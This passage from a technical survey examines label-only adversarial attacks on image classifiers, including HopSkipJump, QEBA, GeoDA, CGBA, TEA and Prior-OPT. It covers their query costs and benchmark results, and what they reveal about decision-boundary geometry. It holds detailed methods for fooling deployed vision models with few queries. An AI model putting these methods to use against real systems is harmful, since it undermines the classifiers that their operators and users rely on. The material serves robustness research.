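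Głuch and Urbanke study a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. They prove that to come close to the full white-box error rate, an attacker needs a number of queries that grows in proportion to the number of training examples. Their data lie on two parallel line segments in a plane, one for each label. The boundary between the segments bends depending on where the nearest examples lie, so queries in one place reveal nothing about its shape elsewhere. An attacker could locate a straight boundary on the same data with only two binary searches, however many examples there were.

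They also consider networks with quadratic units that separate two concentric spheres in d dimensions. The boundary is an ellipsoid with about d² parameters, so they expect about d² queries to be enough. They prove a lower bound proportional to d, but only for a simplified model in which all the errors lie in one randomly placed cap. Extending this bound to the quadratic networks depends on a conjecture.

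A further theorem relates the bound to accuracy. If a classifier's error rate is δ, the best white-box attack raises it to η, and each input's probability of being misclassified, taken across training sets, is at most Cδ, then the attacker needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. With C = 1, η = 1 and an error rate of 1%, the bound is five queries. With C = 1, η = ½ and an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, about what other researchers estimated for a quadratic network on the spheres, it is still only 64. Accuracy can therefore protect against an attacker with few queries, but the protection is slight at realistic error rates.

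### Optimisation from one-bit answers

A convergence proof for an optimisation method gives an upper bound on the number of queries it needs. Chen and colleagues cite optimal rates for convex problems in which an algorithm sees two function values per step, but they consider label-only attacks harder because each answer is binary. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* proves convergence with one-bit tests, but only when the ray distance is smooth and convex.

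That theorem depends on d in much the same way as the floors do. With large batches, its guarantee depends almost entirely on the total number of one-query tests divided by d, not on how the attacker batches them. The 840,000 queries needed to reduce the bound to a quarter on Inception-v4 would fall to about 9,700 on CIFAR-10. So even if the theorem's assumptions held, an attack with momentum would still need more queries for larger images.

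### How accurate a direction an attack needs

An attacker wants a nearby adversarial point and doesn't need an accurate estimate of the boundary's normal. HopSkipJump makes progress even with estimates that are 89 degrees off. On a flat boundary at distance D, however, a successful perturbation of length FD must have a cosine of at least 1/F with the normal. The second lower bound therefore applies to the whole attack, and after k queries the perturbation typically can't be much shorter than D√(d/k).

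The best gradient-based attacks find a median boundary distance of about 0.1 on ImageNet. With that value, the flat-boundary minimum is 1.2 after 1,000 queries, 0.55 after 5,000 and 0.27 after 20,000. HopSkipJump's medians, measured on other images and networks, were 9.75, 2.30 and 0.84, or roughly eight times the minimum after 1,000 queries and three times after 20,000. On CIFAR-10 this limit disappears after 3,072 queries, which fits the finding that HopSkipJump comes close to the best known distances on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

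The floor matters much less to an attacker who will accept a perturbation well above the minimum. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, which several published tests use, allows an ℓ2 length of up to 19.4 on ImageNet. If D is 0.1, a cosine of about 0.005 would be enough, and the floor would fall to four queries. Wang and colleagues' ADBA needed a median of 273 queries on a ResNet-50 at that limit. Better attacks may close some of this gap, but a boundary is unlikely to stay flat over a distance about 200 times D.

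## Saving queries with image structure, plane geometry and substitute models

The lower bounds on query counts apply to an attacker who knows nothing about the direction of the boundary normal. Most attackers can make a reasonable guess by assuming that the normal consists mainly of smooth patterns, that the boundary is nearly flat, or that another network trained for the same task has similar gradients. A correct assumption can save thousands of queries. If the assumption is wrong, the attack wastes queries or gets stuck far from the minimum perturbation.

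### Probing fewer dimensions

QEBA keeps HopSkipJump's three steps but draws its probes from a subspace, which is the set of all mixtures of m chosen patterns. Let ρ be the length of the part of the unit normal that lies in the subspace. Close to the boundary, the label of a probe depends only on that part, so the probes reveal its direction and nothing about the rest. Li and colleagues prove that the expected cosine between the estimate and the true normal approaches

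cρ√(B/m)

for B orthogonal probes as their length shrinks. The constant c is about 0.8 when m is large.

Suppose the attacker chooses 3,072 of ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, and the boundary's unit normal has a component of length ρ = 0.5 in that subspace. Then 100 probes give an estimate whose cosine with the normal is about 0.8 × 0.5 × √(100/3,072) = 0.07, compared with 0.02 in the full space. Matching this without the subspace would take about 12 times as many probes. But if ρ is zero, every probe runs parallel to the boundary. The labels then depend only on curvature and small errors in the position of the boundary point, so the attacker learns nothing about the normal.

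A subspace improves the estimate only if ρ is above √(m/d), which is 0.14 in this example. A randomly chosen subspace typically holds a component of just that length, so reducing the number of dimensions doesn't help by itself. The attacker has to know something about images. QEBA has three versions, each with 9,408 dimensions:

- QEBA-S draws random values on a 56 by 56 grid for each colour and enlarges the result smoothly to 224 by 224 pixels.
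- QEBA-F mixes only the lowest quarter of the wave frequencies in each direction.
- QEBA-I computes gradients for 280,000 images on five substitute models and keeps the patterns that account for most of their variation.

Li and colleagues report that ρ can reach 0.5 with this many dimensions. They put the resulting cosine at about 0.06, but their formula gives 0.04, which is twice the value for the full space.

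In their targeted tests on ImageNet, with the limit of about 8 grey levels, the three versions of QEBA succeeded on 36% to 42% of the pairs of pictures after 5,000 queries, compared with 16% for HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries, QEBA succeeded on 74% to 76% and HopSkipJump on 50%. QEBA-I, the only version that needed substitute models, used five of them but did no better than the other two, which rely on gradients being smooth. Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 gradients were too few to find the best patterns in such a large space.

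The subspace also limits the final result, because the cosine can't exceed ρ however many probes the attacker sends. If the boundary is flat and D away, a perturbation made only of patterns from the subspace must be at least D/ρ long to reach it, which is 2D when ρ is 0.5. The QEBA experiments stopped well before this mattered. At a stricter limit of 2.5 grey levels, QEBA was still far ahead after 20,000 queries, with 66% to 70% against 28%. But that limit allows an ℓ2 distance of 3.9, and the best gradient-based attacks find median distances of about 0.1 on ImageNet.

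### Relying on low curvature

On a flat boundary the normal is the same everywhere, so an estimate made at any boundary point also gives the direction from the original image x to the nearest boundary point. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) introduced qFool, which assumes that the boundary curves little around adversarial examples. *GeoDA*, which shares two authors with DeepFool, makes the same assumption about the boundary near ordinary images. *Triangle Attack* (2021) describes GeoDA as replacing the boundary near x with a hyperplane through a nearby boundary point, estimating the normal there, and following that estimate from x until the label changes. DeepFool takes the same kind of step but uses gradients, while GeoDA uses only labels.

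GeoDA depends heavily on how well it estimates the boundary's normal. On a flat boundary at distance D, a cosine of 0.02 between the estimated and true normals gives a perturbation of 50D, and a cosine of 0.07 gives about 14D. HopSkipJump can work with worse estimates because each step starts from the last boundary point and keeps most of the earlier progress. GeoDA therefore has more to gain from low-frequency probes, which it also uses. qFool can restrict its probes to a fixed subspace too.

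Curvature can make the method fail. Suppose x is at (0, 0) and the attack succeeds only inside a disc of radius 1 centred at (3, 0). At the boundary point (3, 1) the normal is vertical, and a vertical ray from x never meets the disc. In general, if the boundary has radius of curvature R, the normal turns by about s/R radians between the boundary point nearest x and another a short distance s along the boundary. This problem is most likely with small target regions. Ma and colleagues ran GeoDA only in untargeted attacks because it doesn't support targeted ones.

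GeoDA also calculates how many probes, Nᵢ, to use in iteration i. For a fixed total, its error bound, in which each error shrinks by a factor λ with every later iteration, is smallest when

Nᵢ is proportional to λ^(−2i/3)

so each batch should be larger than the one before by the same factor. With λ = 0.5 the factor is 1.59, and 1,000 probes over five iterations divide into batches of about 65, 103, 163, 259 and 411. This lowers the bound by 12% compared with five equal batches. The saving is modest next to what a good subspace brings, and it depends on a value of λ that the attacker has to guess.

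### The circle through the original image

An attacker can also look for the nearest boundary point within a plane that contains x, a boundary point b and one further direction. A flat boundary cuts this plane in a straight line through b. The point p on that line nearest to x is the foot of the perpendicular from x, so the triangle x, p, b has a right angle at p. By Thales's theorem, p lies on the circle whose diameter is the segment from x to b.

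The attacker doesn't know how the line is tilted but only has to search the circle. The arc from b to p lies on the successful side and the arc from p to x on the original side, so bisection finds p. For example, let x be (0, 0), let the boundary be the line x₂ = 1 and let b be (3, 1). The circle meets the boundary at b and at p = (0, 1), the boundary point nearest x. HopSkipJump, starting from the same b with a perfect estimate of the normal, needed three iterations to come within 3% of the minimum distance.

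The circle is ‖b − x‖cos ψ away from x in a direction at angle ψ to the segment from x to b. Every point on it except b is closer to x than b is, so the search cannot lengthen the perturbation. A crossing always exists, even on a curved boundary, because the two ends of the arc have different labels. But on the wrong half of the circle, the first crossing may be b itself, which leaves the perturbation no shorter.

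In a real image, the choice of plane matters more than the search within it. Suppose b is 40D from x and the plane contains an estimate of the normal whose cosine with the true normal is 0.02. The nearest boundary point in that plane is 31.2D from x. HopSkipJump's usual step from the same position reaches 31.4D, so the exact search improves almost nothing. With a cosine of 0.07, the nearest point is 13.5D away. The circle is more useful close to the minimum, where HopSkipJump's steps overshoot and it must find a workable length by trial and error.

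SurFree (2021) searches such circles without estimating the normal. It picks the plane's second direction at random from low-frequency patterns, searches the arc, and moves on to another plane. On a flat boundary, by the cosine formula for label averaging, 100 one-query probes locate the normal about as well as exact searches along 64 separate directions. To match this, SurFree would have to search each arc in fewer than two queries.

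CGBA (2023) does estimate the normal, and searches in the plane that contains this estimate and the segment from x to b. It queries the arc at 45 degrees to the segment, then at 67.5, then at 78.75, halving the remaining angle to 90 degrees until a query returns the original label. It then runs a binary search along the arc between that point and b.

A narrow target region may occupy only a short piece of the arc next to b, so the variant CGBA-H searches from the other end. It starts at half the angle between the segment and the estimated normal, halves this angle until the query succeeds, and then bisects the straight line from that point to x. Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, compared CGBA-H with CGBA in targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet image pairs. On a ResNet-50, the median ℓ2 distance after 10,000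 queries was 10.2 for CGBA-H and 22.1 for CGBA. On a ViT the difference was small, and CGBA was slightly ahead after 20,000 queries.

On a curved boundary, searching one arc no longer reaches the nearest point in the plane. In the disc example, that point is at a distance of 2 from x. Starting from (3, 1), at a distance of 3.16, successive circle searches reach distances of 2.53, 2.17 and 2.05, approaching the point that GeoDA's ray missed.

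### Tangents, triangles and bridges

Tangent Attack, from 2021, keeps HopSkipJump's fixed step length but changes the step's direction. The points one step away from b form a circle around b in the plane, or a hemisphere in the full space. Tangent Attack chooses the point where a line from x just touches the circle or hemisphere, because that line is tilted furthest towards the normal. In the example with b at (3, 1), a step of length 1 along the normal gives a distance of 1.80 after bisection, while a step of the same length to the tangent point gives 1.67. A generalised version replaces the hemisphere with half an ellipsoid.

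Triangle Attack forms a triangle from x, the current adversarial image and a candidate for the next one, in a plane that it draws from low-frequency patterns. It doesn't estimate the normal. The longer side of a triangle lies opposite the larger angle, so the candidate is closer to x than the current image is if the angle at the candidate is larger than the angle at the current image. If the angle at the candidate is a right angle, it lies on SurFree's circle, and a larger angle puts the candidate even closer to x. The attack tries larger angles after successes and smaller ones after failures.

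*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) mixes the current direction from x with the estimated normal to the boundary, giving the normal a weight k. As k grows from zero, the distance to the boundary along the mixed direction first shrinks and then grows. Binary search finds k_bridge, the value at which the distance returns to its initial value, and the attack then uses two-thirds of k_bridge. On a flat boundary, the best direction would lie halfway in angle between the starting direction and the one at k_bridge, so k would be roughly half k_bridge. The two-thirds rule is empirical, and the difference may be due to curvature. TtBA also checks whether it is stuck in a local optimum and tries to escape if it is.

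Ma and colleagues tested several of these attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives average ℓ2 distances in untargeted attacks after 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 75.4 / 20.6 / 11.6 | 37.8 / 9.0 / 5.6 |
| Tangent Attack | 67.5 / 20.4 / 11.7 | 37.9 / 9.1 / 5.7 |
| SurFree | 51.7 / 22.8 / 13.8 | 28.2 / 10.2 / 6.3 |
| GeoDA | 29.2 / 12.5 / 9.7 | 18.9 / 8.0 / 6.3 |
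| Triangle Attack | 27.2 / 23.7 / 22.1 | 12.8 / 11.1 / 10.1 |

The tangent made hardly any difference here. It helped more in targeted attacks on Inception-v4, where it lowered the average after 10,000 queries from 33.0 to 27.1. The three attacks that use low-frequency patterns were well ahead after 1,000 queries, but by 10,000 HopSkipJump had overtaken all of them on the ViT, as expected if the subspace leaves out part of the normal. Triangle Attack hardly improved after its first 1,000 queries, so its early lead helps only an attacker who plans to stop there.

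Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) tested CGBA, which Ma and colleagues did not, in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. In untargeted attacks on 200 images per network, CGBA's average ℓ2 distance on a ViT after 10,000 queries was 1.7, against 4.6 for HopSkipJump. On a ResNet-50 the order was reversed, with 9.5 for CGBA and 4.7 for HopSkipJump. The circle search evidently works very well on some networks but not on all of them.

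### Using the edges of the target picture

Estimating a normal seems a poor use of queries when a targeted attack has just begun and the image is still far from x. TEA, which Swaminathan and Akgün introduced, spends its first few hundred queries differently. It starts from a picture of the target class and marks its edges with a Sobel filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness. Blurring the result gives a mask M with values near 1 along edges and near 0 in smooth areas. The attack then repeats the update

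x′ ← x′ + α(x − x′)(1 − M)

pixel by pixel, where α is the step size. Smooth areas move towards the original image while the outlines of the target picture stay. When a step loses the target label, TEA turns to small square patches where the two images still differ a lot. It blends each patch towards the original, fading the change out at the patch's border so as not to create new edges. After 25 failures in a row it hands over to CGBA-H.

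Across four ImageNet networks, TEA took an average of 251 queries to cut the ℓ2 distance between the two pictures by 60%. The next fastest method, AHA, which uses the results of earlier random steps to guide later ones, took 845. On the ResNet-50, TEA's median distance after about 600 queries was 45.6, compared with 61.2 for AHA and 66.8 for CGBA-H. By 5,000 queries, TEA and AHA both had a median distance of about 18, and by 10,000, AHA's was slightly lower.

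A distance of 45.6 is a root-mean-square change of 30 grey levels, so at 600 queries the picture still shows the outlines of another object. TEA is therefore better seen as a fast way to find a starting point. It also assumes that the classifier recognises the target class by its edges. Swaminathan and Akgün cite Geirhos and colleagues in support, but that work is best known for showing that ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture. If the important texture lies in smooth areas, the first stage will lose the target label early.

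### Searching in a latent space

Latent Geometric Chords (LGC), the attack that Khine and colleagues propose, learns its patterns from data. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder E turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder G turns the code back into an image. With z₀ = E(x), the attack changes the code to z and queries the image

x + G(z) − G(z₀)

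The attack uses labels to estimate a normal to the decision boundary in the latent space, with 30√t probes in iteration t, and searches along CGBA's circle there. The decoder loses fine detail, so G(z) alone would be blurred. Adding only the difference between two decoded images to the original avoids most of that loss.

Khine and colleagues explain the attack's efficiency partly by a theorem that all possible differences between two decoded images form a set of up to 2k dimensions, where k is the length of the code. In any one attack, however, z₀ is fixed and only z varies, so the attack has at most k dimensions to search. The circle also loses its guarantee, because a code closer to z₀ need not give a smaller change in the pixels.

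In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, LGC's average ℓ2 distance was 7.3 after 1,000 queries and 2.4 after 10,000, the latter about half of HopSkipJump's. On the ViT, LGC's distance was smaller than CGBA's after 1,000 queries (11.0 against 13.2) but much larger after 10,000 (3.1 against 1.7). Khine and colleagues argue that the larger changes are less visible, but the structural similarity scores at that point were 0.996 and 0.993, where 1 means identical, so there was little room for improvement.

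LGC's targeted results are probably less impressive than they look. After 10,000 queries on ResNet-50, its average distance was a sixth of CGBA's, and its median was 11.2. But CGBA's median was 74.1 in Khine and colleagues' test and 22.1 in Swaminathan and Akgün's, while CGBA-H's was 50.9 in the first and 10.2 in the second. The tests used different image pairs, but that hardly explains gaps this large. If CGBA-H performed as well as it did in the second test, LGC would have no clear advantage over it. HopSkipJump did better in the first test, with a median of 18.2 compared with 81.6 in the second, so each comparison seems to include at least one badly tuned rival.

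LGC may also need more than labels to begin a targeted attack. If the code of the target picture doesn't produce the target label, the attack adjusts the code by gradient descent on a classifier's loss. An attacker who sees only labels would need a substitute model to compute that loss.

### Borrowing gradients from substitute models

An attacker can compute a substitute model's gradient without using any queries. If the gradient's cosine with the true normal is 0.1, it is about as accurate as an estimate from 2,360 one-query probes on ImageNet. But the attacker doesn't know the cosine in advance, and it may be close to zero or negative. Attacks that use such a guess, known as a prior, differ mainly in how they check whether it is accurate.

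Biased Boundary Attack (2019) keeps the random walk of Boundary Attack but biases the steps towards low-frequency patterns and the substitute model's gradient. It still queries each step and rejects those that fail, so a wrong prior can't undo earlier progress, though it can waste many queries because the attack's designers chose the prior's weight by experiment. Ma and colleagues found that with a ResNet-50 as the substitute and a ViT as the attacked model, the attack's average distance after 1,000 queries was 29.8, better than HopSkipJump's 37.8. After 10,000 queries it was 9.6, much worse than HopSkipJump's 5.6.

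*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) describes SQBA, which relies entirely on the substitute until progress stalls. SQBA takes a large sign step along the substitute's gradient and bisects back towards x. It then computes further substitute gradients at several points along the line from x to the substitute's own adversarial example, and follows the one that leads to the closest successful image. Park and colleagues found that these gradients start almost parallel to the line and are nearly perpendicular to it after a fifth of the way, so the attack uses only points beyond that. Once the step that still succeeds becomes very short, SQBA switches from the substitute to HopSkipJump's estimate, with a tenth of the usual number of probes.

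In untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with one fixed limit on the ℓ2 size of the change, SQBA succeeded on 38.4% of images within 100 queries with a MobileNet-V2 substitute and 28.1% with a GoogLeNet substitute, compared with 1.2% for HopSkipJump. After 1,000 queries, the rates were 82.0%, 79.2% and 60.5%, respectively. Much of SQBA's early advantage must come from its starting point, since 100 queries are barely enough for HopSkipJump's first estimate of the normal.

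Prior-OPT, from Ma and colleagues, is the ray-search attack from which PARS-OPT takes its use of substitutes. It weights the prior by the slope of the ray distance along it, which it measures on the attacked model by binary search. It combines the random directions into one vector with Sign-OPT's one-query tests and measures the slope along that vector in the same way. With one prior of cosine α and q directions in all, the mean squared cosine of the estimate is

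α² + (1 − α²)(1 + (2/π)(q − 2))/(d − 1)

On ImageNet with q = 200, a prior with α = 0.1 gives a cosine of about 0.104, compared with 0.029 for Sign-OPT. If α is zero, the cosine remains 0.029. If α is negative, the measured slope has the opposite sign, so the attack reverses the prior's direction.

The Prior-Sign-OPT variant saves queries by using only one per prior and recording only the sign of the slope. The prior then has the same weight as any random direction, and α = 0.1 gives a cosine of only 0.036. Even a perfect prior would give a cosine of at most 0.07, because 199 directions with no useful information would each have the same weight as the prior.

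The next table shows how much the choice of substitute matters, using Ma and colleagues' average ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on ImageNet after 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 queries. ResNet and Inception are convolutional networks, while Swin, ViT and ConViT are transformers.

| Attacked model | Substitute | Sign-OPT, no substitute | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 37.2 / 21.2 / 4.8 | 18.4 / 7.1 / 2.2 |
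| Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 86.7 / 48.2 / 8.8 | 49.3 / 18.1 / 4.0 |
| Swin | ResNet-50 | 86.4 / 53.4 / 9.9 | 69.4 / 39.4 / 9.6 |
| ViT | ResNet-50 | 51.1 / 25.3 / 4.6 | 42.8 / 22.7 / 5.2 |
| ViT | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 51.1 / 25.3 / 4.6 | 26.5 / 11.3 / 3.6 |

When the substitute was similar in design to the attacked model, Prior-OPT's perturbations after 2,000 queries were about a third as long as Sign-OPT's. They were only 10% to 26% shorter when a convolutional substitute was used against a transformer, and on the ViT they were slightly longer than Sign-OPT's by 10,000 queries. Adding a transformer as a second substitute restored most of the gain. On Swin, the average perturbation length after 10,000 queries fell from 9.6 with one substitute to 4.9 with two and 2.6 with five. An attacker who doesn't know the design of the attacked model should therefore use several different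 substitutes.

SQBA likewise depends on how well the substitute matches the target. On the ViT, its average after 1,000 queries was 21.7 with ResNet-50 as the substitute and 12.9 with ConViT. Triangle Attack reached 12.8 without a substitute, so at that budget low-frequency patterns worked about as well as a well-matched network.

In long targeted attacks, Prior-OPT can do worse than using no prior. After 20,000 queries on Inception-v4, with one substitute, its average was 19.8, compared with 16.3 for Sign-OPT and 11.7 for Prior-Sign-OPT. This may be because a ray that reaches the target label on the attacked model can fail to reach it on the substitute. Prior-OPT then has to compute the prior for another label, and the gradient may have little to do with the boundary the attacker wants to cross.

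## What these attacks show about the shape of decision boundaries

Query-saving attacks rely on the assumption that boundaries are nearly flat, that their normals vary smoothly, or that different networks have similar normals. Minimal-perturbation attacks are also useful for testing these assumptions, because each successful run produces a boundary point and its distance from the input, and anyone with access to gradients can compute the normal at that point. Most studies that do this use DeepFool or a close variant, so their distances are upper bounds on the true distance to the boundary.

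### Near in one direction, far in most

If the boundary is flat and at a distance D, a line through the image meets it after a distance of D/|c|, where c is the cosine of the angle between the line and the boundary normal. For a random line, c² averages 1/d, because the squares of a unit vector's components along any d perpendicular axes add up to 1 and no axis is special. A typical random line therefore meets the boundary at a distance of about

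√d · D

This is 55D on CIFAR-10 and 388D on ImageNet. Individual lines vary a great deal. On ImageNet, one in twenty meets the boundary within about 200D, and half within about 575D.

Random noise of length √d · D changes each colour value by a root-mean-square average of D. The best gradient-based attacks find a median distance D of about 0.1 on ImageNet, so noise would need an amplitude of about 25 grey levels to reach a flat boundary at that distance, while the minimal perturbation changes each value by 0.07 of a grey level. An image can therefore be very close to the boundary and still keep its label under clearly visible noise.

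Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already separated robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the √d result to curved boundaries and to searches within a random subspace. If the subspace has m dimensions, the part of the unit normal that lies inside it typically has length √(m/d), so the nearest boundary point in the subspace is about √(d/m) · D away. A subspace with 1% of the dimensions brings the distance down to about 10D. For one image, they used a subspace of mixtures of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with about 1/228 as many dimensions as the image, and the smallest mixture that changed the label was invisible.

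Curvature matters because a random line runs almost parallel to the boundary for a long way. Over a sideways distance t, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about t²/(2R). For t = √d · D, the bend is dD²/(2R), which is smaller than D only if R is above dD/2, or 75,000D on ImageNet. In a subspace of m dimensions, the required radius is m times smaller. The theorem's condition has the same form with a larger constant, and for a subspace with 1% of the dimensions it requires a radius of at least about 500D.

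Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 images for each of four networks, two of them trained on ImageNet. For each image, they searched a random subspace with a method similar to DeepFool and divided the distance they found by √(d/m) times the full-space distance, so a ratio of 1 means the prediction was exact. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces ranging from the whole space down to 1% of its dimensions. At 1%, it was 1.04 for both ImageNet networks. Almost none of the extra 0.04 is due to chance in a subspace of 1,500 dimensions, so the boundary may bend slightly away from the images.

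The agreement is impressive, but it covers ratios only up to 10, not the 388 predicted for single random lines. An average would not work for single lines anyway, because the mean of 1/|c| is infinite on a flat boundary. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later derived bounds for other kinds of noise and reported that these bounds accurately predicted the robustness of deep networks.

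### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Let F be the difference between two labels' scores, so that F = 0 on the boundary between them, and let H be the matrix of F's second derivatives. The size of the curvature at a boundary point, in a direction v along the boundary, is

|κ| = |vᵀHv| / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖)

In the studies below, curvature is positive where the boundary bends round the image and negative where it bends away. The parabola x₂ = x₁² has a curvature of 2 at its lowest point, so its radius of curvature there is ½. This is why DeepFool found the nearest point when it started on the axis at heights up to ½, but not from a height of 1.

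In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) studied the decision boundaries of LeNet and Network in Network. They computed the curvature in all directions at the boundary points closest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The curvature was close to zero in the great majority of directions. It was marked in a few, where it was more often negative than positive.

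The curved directions turned out to be partly the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues took the most curved directions at 100 training images, extracted the patterns they had in common, and found that the boundary near 1,000 new images also curved far more along these patterns than in random directions. The strongest patterns look like small patches of stripes. An earlier version of the work, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured how much of various vectors lies in the subspace of the first 200 patterns:

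| Vector | LeNet | Network in Network |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The entries are lengths after projection, as a fraction of the original length. The value for noise is what chance predicts, √(200/3,072). For adversarial perturbations, about 40% of the squared length lies in these 200 dimensions, which are 6.5% of the total. If an attacker knew these 200 patterns, 100 of HopSkipJump's probes would give an estimate whose cosine with the normal on LeNet is about 0.31, instead of 0.14. A minimal perturbation runs along the normal, at right angles to the curved directions at the same image, but it can overlap with these patterns because a pattern that lies along the boundary at one image can have a large component along the normal at another.

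In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched two ResNets for the boundary point nearest to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They then searched for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. On the ordinarily trained network, the perturbations were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction.

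If the boundaries were flat, a search could not find dozens of mutually orthogonal adversarial directions. Once the search has excluded the normal to a flat boundary, every remaining direction runs parallel to that boundary and never meets it. CIFAR-10 has nine rival labels, so an exact search would find at most nine directions. The boundary must therefore curve around the image in dozens of directions, unless the search was too inexact to exclude the normals. Paiton and colleagues found positive curvature at every boundary point they examined, although the average over all 3,072 dimensions tended to be negative. The curvature was also much larger in the subspaces that contain the nearest boundary points than in random ones, so a boundary can appear flat when it is probed in random directions.

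The formula for κ needs smooth second derivatives, which ReLU networks don't have. Their boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at creases, so *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) defines curvature as the angle between neighbouring pieces. The formula gives zero within each piece, so the curvature measured for a ReLU network depends on how the experimenter smooths over the creases. Paiton and colleagues leave ReLU networks to future work.

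### Can an attack that assumes flatness test it?

The success of GeoDA or CGBA is weak evidence that decision boundaries are flat. CGBA's circle search finds a crossing whatever the shape of the boundary. GeoDA needs only enough flatness to outperform other attacks for a few thousand queries, and on a ViT, HopSkipJump had overtaken it by 10,000 queries.

DeepFool assumes that a classifier's scores are linear near the image, but this assumption can fail. If it held, DeepFool's displacement would be parallel to the boundary normal. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between them on two modern CIFAR-10 networks and found values of only 0.21 and 0.14. These values rule out linear scores over the length of the perturbation. They don't quite rule out a flat boundary, because DeepFool also steps in the wrong direction if the gradient of the scores changes direction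 between the image and the boundary.

Curvature studies may also suffer from selection bias, because they measure the boundary at the points an attack returns, and a method that follows tangents may stop more readily where the boundary is flat. The √(d/m) test is less exposed to this bias because its prediction could have failed, but it uses the same kind of search for both distances. If the search overestimates D threefold in the full space, as DeepFool does on some ResNets, but less in a subspace, the true ratio is larger than the measured one. On LeNet, where DeepFool's cosine was 0.89, the error is probably small. Repeating the test on current networks with a stronger attack would be more informative than further success by attacks that assume flatness.

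### Connected regions

Fawzi and colleagues (2018) tested whether each label's region consists of many small islands, as a boundary close to every image might suggest. They tried to join pairs of images with the same predicted label by a path that stays inside that label's region. Their program checks the straight line between the two images. If the line leaves the region, the program moves the midpoint back inside with a minimal perturbation and repeats the procedure on both halves. It found a path for all 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs on CaffeNet. It also succeeded when the second image was a photograph of something else, or pure noise, that a targeted perturbation had pushed into the region. The paths had ten intermediate points on average and were about 0.01% longer than a straight line.

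The decision regions are not convex. A random mixture of two images from one region kept the label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually lost it.

The near-straight paths partly reflect how close the boundaries are. If a tiny change can move almost any image into almost any region, it can also bring points on almost any path back into the desired region. The program checks only sampled points, spaced at a ten-thousandth of the distance between the images, and Fawzi and colleagues say that this is not a formal certificate. Proofs of connectedness exist for restricted networks. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) describes one that covers networks in which no layer is wider than the one before and the activation functions are strictly increasing, which excludes ReLU.

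Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested whether decision regions have holes. A ring is connected, but a loop around its hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring. They joined four images with the same label into a loop and stretched a mesh across it, using DeepFool-style steps to move mesh points with the wrong label back into the region. They accepted a mesh once every patch either passed a check of sampled labels or had the right label at its corners and was smaller than about half a grey level. They found an acceptable mesh for all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each of six ImageNet networks, including the transformers ViT-B and Swin.

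The method can fail to fill a loop, which makes the result more informative. In an artificial region with a known hole, it left the loop unfilled when the hole's radius was half a grey level or more, though it missed smaller holes. On CIFAR-100 it filled all 2,000 loops for trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 for untrained ones, whose scores Swaminathan and Akgün had to adjust so that the networks would use more than one label. Loops were also easier to fill for transformers than for older convolutional networks. On Swin, 41.5% of the loops needed no repair or subdivision, compared with 6.5% on DenseNet-121. These differences also depend on which images each network contributed, so they don't show that transformer regions are simpler.

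### One perturbation for many images

If normals at different images were unrelated, a perturbation made for one image would do little to another. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single perturbation v can change the labels of most images. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images:

1. If x + v already has a different label from x, go on to the next image.
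2. Otherwise, run DeepFool from x + v and add the result to v.
3. If v is now longer than a limit ξ, move it to the nearest point within the limit.

It repeats the pass until v changes the labels of a chosen share of the images. With 10,000 training images and an ℓ∞ limit of 10 grey levels, the resulting perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, depending on the network. Even 500 training images, fewer than one per class, produced a perturbation that changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

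In ℓ2 length, these perturbations fall between minimal perturbations and the random noise needed to change a label. The ℓ2 version was limited to 4% of the length of an average image, about 21 times the average length of DeepFool's perturbations on GoogLeNet, and it changed that network's label for 82% of images. If the boundary were flat, random noise would typically have to be 388 times as long as the minimal perturbation to change the label.

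Different networks also share some of this geometry. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the five other networks, while the one for GoogLeNet changed 39% to 46%. Attacks that use substitute models depend on this kind of similarity. Training VGG-F for five more epochs on images with universal perturbations lowered the share of changed labels only from 93.7% to 76.2%, because the algorithm found a new perturbation for the retrained network.

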